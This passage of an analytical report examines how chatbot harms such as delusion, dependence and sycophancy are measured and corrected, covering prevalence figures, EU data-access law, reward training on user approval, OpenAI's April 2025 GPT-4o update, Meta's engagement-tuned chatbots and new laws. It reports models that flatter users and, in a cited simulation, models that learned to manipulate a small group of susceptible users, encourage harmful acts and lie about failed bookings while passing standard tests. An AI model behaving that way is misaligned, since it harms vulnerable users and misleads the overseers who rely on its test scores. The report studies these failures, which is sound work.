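| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
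| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users that month, according to a press report that Sharma and colleagues cite. The percentages therefore correspond to at least 560,000 people in the first row and 1.2 million in each of the others, with some people counted in more than one row.

OpenAI counted signs of trouble in the user, whether the chatbot replied well or badly, and many of these people would have been in trouble anyway, so these figures are not counts of people whom ChatGPT harmed. Sharma and colleagues graded the exchange between user and chatbot, so the similarity between 0.07% and 0.076% doesn't mean the two companies found the same thing.

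A weekly figure also can't show how long attachment lasts. If the same people showed signs of attachment every week, they would make up 0.15% of users over a year. If they were different people every week, the total would be 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%. Lasting attachment in a small group is a different problem from brief attachment in a large one. To tell which is happening, OpenAI would have to follow users for months and publish how many remained in the category.

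OpenAI has since worked to help ChatGPT recognise risk that becomes clear only over time, which it calls a difficult, long-term challenge. So far that work covers self-harm and harm to others, but not attachment or beliefs that harden slowly.

### Why rare harms produce false alarms

OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 700 of every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. The software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags just 0.1% of everyone else:

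- true cases flagged: 0.9 × 700 = 630
- false alarms: 0.001 × 999,300 ≈ 1,000

The company would report 0.16% when the true rate is 0.07%, and six in ten flagged users would be false positives. If the number of real cases then fell by half, the number of flags would fall by only 19%, from about 1,630 to 1,315. A slight change in the definition could easily change the count by more. OpenAI cautions that its estimates may change materially as its methods change, and that later figures may not be directly comparable.

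Clinicians can check the labels, but they disagree with one another. OpenAI's experts agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether replies to people in distress were desirable, compared with the 50% expected if they had picked yes or no at random.

### How many conversations it takes to detect a change

Suppose a developer suspects that a new model distorts users' beliefs slightly more often than the old one, so that the severe rate rises by a tenth, from 0.076% to 0.0836%. It gives the old model to one group (or "arm") and the new model to another. By the same standards as in the toaster example (80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level), the number of conversations needed in each arm is

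n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and 7.85 is 2.8 squared. This comes to about 2.2 million conversations per arm. They would contain only about 1,650 severe cases with the old model and 1,810 with the new one. The developer needs roughly that many cases however rare the harm is, so a harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many conversations.

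| What the developer counts | Starting rate | To detect a 10% rise | To detect a 50% rise | To detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential, all subjects | 0.076% | 2.2 million | 103,000 | 31,000 |
| Any moderate or severe potential, relationships and lifestyle | 8% | 19,000 | 880 | 260 |

The formula assumes independent conversations, but one person's chats resemble each other. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of conversations per user and ρ is how strongly they resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With 20 conversations per user and a ρ of 0.05 (both invented), the 2.2 million becomes about 4.2 million. Classifier errors would raise it further.

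The two arms together need 4.4 million conversations, before any such correction. A service with 100 million conversations a day collects that many in about an hour. To match it, an outside team would need well over a hundred trials the size of Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots, which produced about 37,000 rated conversations.

Outsiders have a better chance of detecting the change in the second row of the table. If a new model doubled the rate of bad conversations about relationships, 260 conversations with each version would probably be enough to show it, and a university could read 520 transcripts. But the conversations have to be a random sample of users' chats, which only the developer can draw.

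### Experiments that last for months

A developer can find a difference between models in an hour of traffic, but not an effect that takes half a year to develop. To measure such an effect, it has to randomly assign users to different versions, keep them on those versions for months, and then compare how the groups are doing.

A new version's effects are easier to measure on a chatbot than on a feed. A chatbot writes its replies to each person separately, so the version one user gets mostly doesn't affect what another user reads. On a feed, the comparison group can read posts that other people wrote to suit the new version. Chatbot users can still affect each other, for example when half a school class uses one version and talks to the other half.

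The difficulty is mostly practical. Developers replace their models every few months, and sometimes change them without changing the name, as Kirgis and colleagues found with GPT-5. People whom a chatbot has made miserable may also close their accounts, and then they are missing from the logs that the developer checks for this harm. A developer also can't ethically leave people on a version that it has good reason to think is harmful.

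Academic trials of chatbots and loneliness have lasted about a month, whereas Stray and colleagues altered people's feeds for six months. A month-long trial would have missed most of the slow loss in the Chinese students' entrance exam results, as would any trial that measured outcomes from chat logs.

### Surveys matched to records of use

Loneliness, sleep and exam results occur outside the chat, so somebody has to ask about them. In a linked survey, people answer questions and let a researcher connect their answers to a record of their chatbot use. The researcher can then see how well-being varies with the amount and kind of use, without relying on people's memory of how long they spent chatting.

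Such surveys are much better at showing who is struggling than why. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, rather than become lonely from using it, as with the heaviest users in Fang and colleagues' trial. A developer is in the best position to solve this problem by randomly assigning users to one of two versions of the chatbot and then surveying both groups.

Surveys are also bad at finding rare harm. Suppose a company invites 10,000 users, ten of whom are in serious trouble. If a fifth of users normally answer, but people in serious trouble answer half as often, the company gets about 2,000 replies. Only one of them comes from a person in serious trouble, and an analyst would probably hesitate to raise a single reply with the product team.

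### Simulated users

Outsiders can test a chatbot without access to customers by having another model play the user, as Kirgis and colleagues did. The tester controls what the simulated user says, which allows close comparisons like the paired-prompt tests for political slant.

What comes out is the chatbot's behaviour in a given situation, which is only half of what one needs to know:

rate of bad conversations = share in which the situation arises × share of those in which the chatbot responds badly

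A simulation can estimate how often a chatbot fails when a user is in a given state, such as mania, but estimating how many users are in that state requires data from real traffic. If a chatbot fails in 30% of simulated manic episodes, how serious that is depends on how many real users are manic. OpenAI similarly says that the error rates in its pre-release tests don't represent average use, because it selects examples that models are likely to fail on.

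Simulations can show that a chatbot keeps reinforcing a false belief for 20 turns, but not how a month of this affects a person. Dohnány and colleagues, for example, had a model play a paranoid employee, so they couldn't observe whether a real person would lose their job or stop seeing friends.

### Donated transcripts

Most chatbot users can save or copy their own conversations, and some are willing to give them to researchers. Outsiders have no other way to read what happened to one person over many months. For example, the logs in Moore and colleagues' study of delusional spirals still contained the early talk about screenplays and physics. Researchers can also use such logs as realistic test material, as they did for *DelusionEval*.

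But the researchers had looked for people who reported harm, so those logs can't be used to estimate how common such harm is. Researchers could instead ask a random sample of users to donate their conversations. For a harm that affects one user in 1,000, they would need about 20,000 donors to expect 20 cases, and people with embarrassing conversations would be the most likely to refuse.

A study of harms that build up slowly needs a random sample of users with a long history for each, which at present only the developers have. Sharma and colleagues used a proper sample of conversations but had no user histories. Moore and colleagues did have histories, but from users who were not properly sampled.

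### What outsiders could see of feeds

The situation was much the same for recommender feeds. Facebook had the logs, experiments and surveys, and the public learned the results mainly from a leak.

Feeds were easier for outsiders to monitor in some ways, though. The posts were often public, so a researcher could count how many were angry. Publishers and political parties, like the one in Poland, also paid staff to watch how their posts performed. Most private chats about loneliness or a strange theory have no such third party, because the chatbot writes the reply and the only person who reads it is the user, who may be delighted with it.

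Outsiders can question a chatbot as often as they like, which helps them find slant in its answers. It helps them much less in detecting dependence, delusion or loss of skill, because these develop in real users over time.

### What European law now requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders some rights to the data of very large platforms and search engines. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) calls this a first for an AI chatbot. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

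By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of ChatGPT. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* lists harm to minors, to elections and to users' physical and mental well-being among these risks. The list covers emotional dependence, delusions and political slant, but probably not an adult programmer's declining ability to debug.

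It is less clear which part of ChatGPT the duties cover. The Commission calls ChatGPT a hybrid service because it sometimes searches the web and sometimes answers without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision doesn't seem to separate these functions, although the Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its private messages. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. OpenAI's statement in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* (2026) mentions only "ChatGPT search". Whether the duties also cover chat matters because people don't usually become emotionally attached to a search function.

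The DSA gives researchers two routes to data. Article 40(12) lets them collect publicly accessible data from a service without being vetted by a regulator, even if they work for a non-profit group. This is useful for studying a network of public posts but almost no use for studying chatbot conversations, because those are private.

Article 40(4) is more promising. It lets vetted researchers request a company's internal data, and they have been able to use it since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules described in the European Commission's *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025) took effect. Applicants go through a national regulator. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that will supervise ChatGPT together with the Commission, explains the requirements in its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Applicants must belong to a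 research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Under European Commission guidance, they must also commit to publishing their results and can request only data that they need to study systemic risks in the EU.

The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to examine whether Google's AI-written summaries draw readers away from news sites. A researcher studying dependence might request, for a random sample of ChatGPT users, the number of conversations OpenAI's own software flagged each month, without any text. These counts would supply much of the missing evidence without revealing what anyone wrote. No one has yet tested whether OpenAI would have to provide them. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that significant barriers to access remain in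 practice, based on researchers' 18 months of work on a pilot programme with the Commission and national regulators.

The DSA should help most with measuring commercial slant. OpenAI announced in the summer of 2026 that it would sell ads in ChatGPT across Europe, and it will have to publish a repository of them. The repository would give testers the list of paying brands they need to check whether payment affects ChatGPT's answers.

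The yearly risk reports may be less useful, judging by those that platforms already publish. Google has added people's unhealthy relationships with chatbots to its list of risks (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). But several companies changed how they score risks, which makes one year hard to compare with the next. Outside auditors also declined to judge many areas that regulators were investigating. KPMG, for example, gave no verdict on how TikTok protects minors, because a regulator was looking into it. The public may therefore have to wait for investigations to end before it gets an outside judgment on the subjects that worry regulators most.

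None of X's three annual reports assessed its chatbot, Grok, as a risk, although Grok is built into the platform and users had it undress real people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X had to include it. The Commission is investigating, and its conclusion should also bear on ChatGPT's chat function. It is also reviewing the whole DSA, including which services the law covers, and aims to finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*.

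## Whether developers correct the harms they measure

Better access to data would let outsiders see what a developer knows, but it wouldn't make the developer act on it. Facebook held back a remedy that its own staff had tested. A chatbot developer has more control over its product than Facebook had, because it trains the model that writes every reply. But developers train those models partly on users' approval, and users sometimes approve of replies that later harm them.

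### How users' approval gets into a model

Once a language model can write, developers train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, software scores them, and the training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score usually combines several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company tries to measure with these signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

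An invented example shows how one extra signal can tip the result. A user shows a chatbot a weak business plan. The main reward signal scores a frank reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.7. A second signal, which predicts how likely the user is to press thumbs-up, scores the frank reply at 0.5 and the flattering one at 0.9. If the developer adds the second signal with a weight of w, the totals are:

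- frank reply: 0.8 + 0.5w
- flattering reply: 0.7 + 0.9w

The flattering reply gets the higher total score once w exceeds 0.25, although it still scores lower on the main signal. Users press the thumbs-up button soon after reading a reply, so their rating can't reflect whether the business failed a year later.

Engineers at Meta have tried this kind of training on real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes software that predicts whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot will give a reply a heart, which happens to about one reply in a thousand. The team chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. They trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, and randomly assigned users to them.

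| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to about 128. To gain those 28 hearts, the training changed the tone of all 100,000 replies, which became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The helpfulness score fell by 16%, which is hard to reconcile with Han and colleagues' claim in their introduction that they maintained helpfulness and safety.

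Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, so the model trained most heavily on hearts started saying goodbye repeatedly for no reason, even to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, so this reward didn't teach them to keep people talking. The goodbyes were easy to spot. For less obvious changes, the team relied on a sentiment classifier and on reading examples, an approach they admit lacks the coverage to detect finer shifts.

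People's approval doesn't favour flattery everywhere. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), another study from Meta, examined three datasets of people's choices between replies. It compared how often people chose the more agreeable reply with how often they chose the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The difference was often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement.

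Personal matters were the worrying exception. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim about morality or another person, the margin in favour of the more agreeable reply rose to 23.4 points. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, so those annotators slightly preferred replies that corrected the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people judge differently when they choose an answer for themselves than when someone asks them to think about values. Similarly, the AI researcher John Schulman, quoted in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025), thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. A developer that collects thumbs-ups from its users gets ratings of this kind. Claude's users, for example, gave above-average ratings to conversations that seemed to have left them with a false belief.

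### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, more recent data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI checked the new version in several ways before releasing it. Offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who received the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other signals, in such tests, so it was partly evaluating the model with the same kind of signal it had just used to train it.

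Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk and its written rules for model behavior, the Model Spec, discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' unease against good metrics, and it launched the update.

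OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A defender of the legibility argument would see this as close to a model case. Users saw bad replies, posted them and complained, and OpenAI withdrew the product four days after the rollout began. Facebook, by contrast, took years to announce broad tests of a remedy for its 2018 ranking change. OpenAI also published an account of its mistakes, including its decision to override its testers.

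The same events also show a weakness in the checks. The update had passed every aggregate measure, and people noticed the problem only because the flattery was so extreme. A version half as flattering would have given testers less to notice and the public less to post about, yet it might still have scored well on thumbs-up ratings. That can't be tested now, but the version that OpenAI restored offers some evidence. It had passed the usual checks and provoked no comparable outcry. Later in 2025, however, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had fallen short in "recognising signs of delusion or emotional dependency", as the Irish news site The Journal reported, though it called such cases rare.

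OpenAI also already had some evidence about dependence. Its safety researchers had helped with the MIT trial in which the heaviest users fared worst. They had also analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. These were the company's first studies of emotional attachment. But the researchers had no formal way to stop a launch. OpenAI said in its account of the GPT-4o update that its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of the process for approving releases.

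According to Lambert, many respected people in the field suspected OpenAI of making ChatGPT sycophantic on purpose. He thinks it was an ordinary error: training pushed too hard on an easy signal, and researchers trusted metrics over their instincts. His explanation seems more plausible because it also explains why OpenAI published such an embarrassing account of what happened. But even if the mistake was honest, a company can repeat it whenever its metrics look good.

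OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block launches over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward signal.

### Models that learned to single out susceptible users

The flattery in April 2025 was widespread, so many people could notice it. It would be harder to notice if a model flattered only the people who welcomed it.

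*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation how this could arise. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on approval from users played by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drugs or theft, and approved of replies that encouraged them to give in. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage them.

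The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible. The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It could recognise the susceptible users from a character description that hinted they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The result also held when the description was less explicit.

Some invented numbers show why a small minority is enough. Suppose 60% of ordinary users approve of a frank reply and 10% approve of an encouraging one, while among susceptible users the figures are 30% and 90%. If 2% are susceptible, the average approval is:

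- frank with everyone: 0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 59.4%
- encouraging with everyone: 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 11.6%
- encouraging only with susceptible users: 0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 60.6%

Treating the two groups differently earns the most approval. A developer watching the average would see it rise by 1.2 points and might reasonably conclude the model had improved.

Standard tests did not reveal the problem when 2% of users were susceptible, as the trained model scored about the same on sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in a booking service, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned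 to talk customers out of travelling.

Williams and colleagues simulated their users and instructed them to reward bad advice. Their experiment shows that a model can learn in training to single out a minority of such users, if they exist and the model can recognise them. In the later test on Meta's real users, Han and colleagues found much milder faults, namely a more cheerful tone and the repeated goodbyes. But they broke down their results by conversation topic and not by how susceptible the user was, so they could have missed a small targeted group.

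More recent work suggests that models adapt to individuals even without such training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a message that invited undue agreement, sometimes with a profile of the user directly before it. The profile increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different person also increased it, while a long analytical text slightly reduced it, so length alone can't explain the effect. The test covered single replies to made-up users, and it doesn't show that any commercial chatbot seeks out susceptible people. But a developer who tests a correction on accounts with no history may overestimate how well it works for regular users.

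OpenAI also said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Lambert says this is hard to test because the company would need invented users who covered the whole range of normal use.

### What a developer can change, compared with a platform

An engineer can change a feed's ranking weights by editing a few numbers, but can't control the people who write the posts. Facebook, for example, couldn't tell Polish political parties to write more pleasant posts.

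A chatbot developer can give its model instructions in ordinary language and change the system prompt within hours, as OpenAI did that Sunday night. It can also publish rules for the model's behaviour, so that outsiders can check replies against them. But a rule has little effect unless the developer trains and tests for it. OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy when the flattering update passed every formal check.

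Reward signals are much more like ranking weights. In Meta's experiment, engineers multiplied a predicted user reaction by 0.1 or 0.3 and then found out how this changed the model's behavior. Facebook's engineers had done much the same with predicted comments. Han and colleagues say they drew on recommender systems, including Facebook's own, which explains the resemblance.

A reward signal is in one respect harder to adjust than a ranking weight. When a platform resets a weight, the next screen of posts changes. But a reward has already shaped the trained model, so the developer must either retrain the model or go back to an earlier copy. Going back is quick but undoes every improvement made since. Retraining was feasible for Meta, where one round took a day or two on 256 high-end chips, but the team still had to test the result.

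Because most users share one model, a good correction reaches nearly all of them at once, but the same model has to suit a programmer, a lonely teenager and someone in a manic episode. Lambert wonders whether the flattering GPT-4o was better for most tasks and bad mainly for personal reflection and debate. If so, it would rightly have scored higher on average across all conversations, and OpenAI needed a separate measure for the conversations where flattery did harm.

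### What has changed since 2025

OpenAI has since built several such measures and has published the fullest available results on whether a developer corrects this kind of harm. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies than with GPT-4o, as well as less sycophancy and emotional reliance. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI also said that its safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations.

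OpenAI released another update on 3 October, after working with more than 170 clinicians. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) presents the update as the result of an effort to build better tests for emotional distress. The company taught the model to encourage contact with other people and measured the effect on emotional reliance in three ways.

| What OpenAI measured | Compared with | Fall in undesirable replies |
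|---|---|---|
| Recent real conversations | GPT-5 of August 2025 | About 80% |
| More than 1,000 difficult conversations, graded by software | GPT-5 of August 2025 | From 50% to 3% of replies |
| 507 replies in difficult conversations, graded by clinicians | GPT-4o | 42% |

Both improvements are large, but the reduction was 94% when software compared the October version of GPT-5 with the August version, and only 42% when clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. If GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o in August, as OpenAI had said, the October version should have improved more on GPT-4o than on the August version. The two sets of conversations may have differed in difficulty, or the software may have overrated a model that OpenAI had trained towards the same written standard. Some independent evidence also supports the improvement, since researchers who tested GPT-5 with simulated delusional users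 found that it behaved much better in October than in August.

All three figures describe the model's replies, but a correction should also show up in users. In one example from OpenAI, a user says they prefer talking to AI over people. The model answers, "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them." It ends by asking what makes talking to it feel easier, which invites another message. The reply is kind and sensible, and it may help. But OpenAI published no comparison of how attached or isolated users were before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether such replies make people less dependent. The same is true of the break reminders ChatGPT now shows in long sessions.

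In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models, addressing the gap it had admitted in May. Later results suggest that the company is using the test. Its newer voice model, GPT-Live-1, scored 0.91 out of 1 on the emotional reliance test, which used deliberately difficult artificial prompts, compared with 0.72 for the older model.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that its latest models remained over 95% reliable on a difficult set of long conversations about self-harm and suicide. It took longer to address risks spread over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT consults them only when there is a serious safety concern, and the company keeps them for a limited time.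 If a user mentions losing a job in one chat and asks about tall bridges in another, ChatGPT could use the note to connect the two.

In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses increased by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. The company doesn't give the starting rates. A 50% increase could mean that safe responses rose from 60% to 90% of cases, or from 20% to 30%, which would leave most responses unsafe. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain errors about people in crisis.

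Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes, so this correction did not make OpenAI's chatbot less popular. Making a chatbot less warm or less agreeable is a harder test, because many users would miss those qualities.

### Retention and advertising

Meta has repeatedly revised its social chatbots with engagement as the goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive models for the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, the team compared each new model with the old one for seven days, measuring breadth (roughly how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much they used them). Seven of eight new models did better, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

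The main reward came from trained annotators' rankings of how engaging replies were. The team also selected training examples partly by predicting whether a user would send another message within ten minutes. When the twelfth version reduced engagement depth by 2.9%, the team traced the drop to excessive training on the reward signal and set a limit to prevent it from happening again. Engagement rose again with the next versions.

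The team quickly and competently corrected what it had decided to measure. It also had safety classifiers, human reviewers and checks for preachy tone, needless refusals and repetitive phrasing. But its list of the most significant response measures contains nothing on loneliness or dependence. A seven-day test would also have ended while a warm chatbot was still near its most appealing, since the advantage of warm chatbots in the British trial shrank over four weeks.

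OpenAI's incentives were different, at least in 2025. In May of that year, Lambert wrote that heavy use raised the company's costs, and that the leading people who train models' behaviour weren't thinking about retention. He also expected competition from companion apps to increase the pressure to keep users. OpenAI has since begun to sell advertising, so an extra hour of chat can bring in revenue, whereas under a flat subscription it only adds to costs. A change that shortened conversations could therefore now reduce OpenAI's revenue, as a calmer feed might have reduced Facebook's, though this doesn't show that OpenAI has trained a model to prolong them.

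### When users miss the old model

Many users resist corrections because they liked the chatbot as it was. According to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two major updates. In the first, in February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. In the second, in August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder and less sycophantic than its predecessor.

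| | Negative posts before | Negative posts after |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% |

People wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, using terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". The researchers counted words and did not diagnose anyone, and people who post on these forums are probably keener than most users.

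A developer that has let people become attached to a chatbot can therefore hurt them by fixing what caused the attachment. The reaction to GPT-5 may have been smaller because OpenAI announced the change beforehand and Replika didn't. But Replika also sells intimate relationships and removed a central part of them, so its users had more to lose.

Complaints also tell a developer more about sudden changes than about gradual harms. In April 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT less flattering in response to public complaints, but after the GPT-5 update, users complained about losing the older, warmer model. People who lose a companion know what changed and who changed it, while someone slowly becoming dependent on one has nothing to complain about yet. A company that simply followed complaints would reduce obvious flattery and restore the warmth users like, regardless of how it affects them over a year.

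### Lawsuits and laws about design

Courts and legislatures, however, can press developers to correct harms. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a commission of Virginia's legislature. In March 2026, another lawsuit alleged that Google's Gemini had driven a man to suicide.

American product liability law allows a plaintiff to argue that a product's design is defective, usually by showing that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. This suits harms that build up slowly, because the plaintiff can argue that memory, flattery and constant encouragement to continue made the whole product dangerous, without having to find one reply that caused a death. Proving that the design caused a particular death is still hard, especially if the person was already ill. Lawsuits also mostly follow disasters, and few people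 would sue over smaller harms such as eating alone more often or getting worse at algebra.

Over 30 states introduced almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 had passed chatbot laws by the end of July. Most of this legislation concerns dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking, and ten of the new measures include provisions specifically for children. A White House executive order discourages states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempts child safety, which is one reason several states concentrated on minors. Adults who become dependent on a chatbot may therefore get less protection than teenagers.

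JCOTS recommends that Virginia regulate design features rather than the content of replies. It is concerned about four features: sycophancy, humanlike design, techniques that prolong conversations, and weak ways of helping people stop. It also advises against separate rules for products sold as companions, because people can form the same attachment to a general-purpose chatbot.

This approach fits harms that no single reply causes, but the commission concedes that little evidence yet links particular features to harm across the population. Legislators would need much more evidence to limit a chatbot's warmth than to ban messages that beg a user to stay, which requires little.

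The commission favors legislating before the evidence is complete, because it judges that voluntary commitments by social media companies largely failed and that scarce public data delayed better policy. It also wants companies to disclose more and legislators to review each law's effects after it passes. That review will matter because a company could comply with a rule requiring break reminders without checking whether users take breaks.
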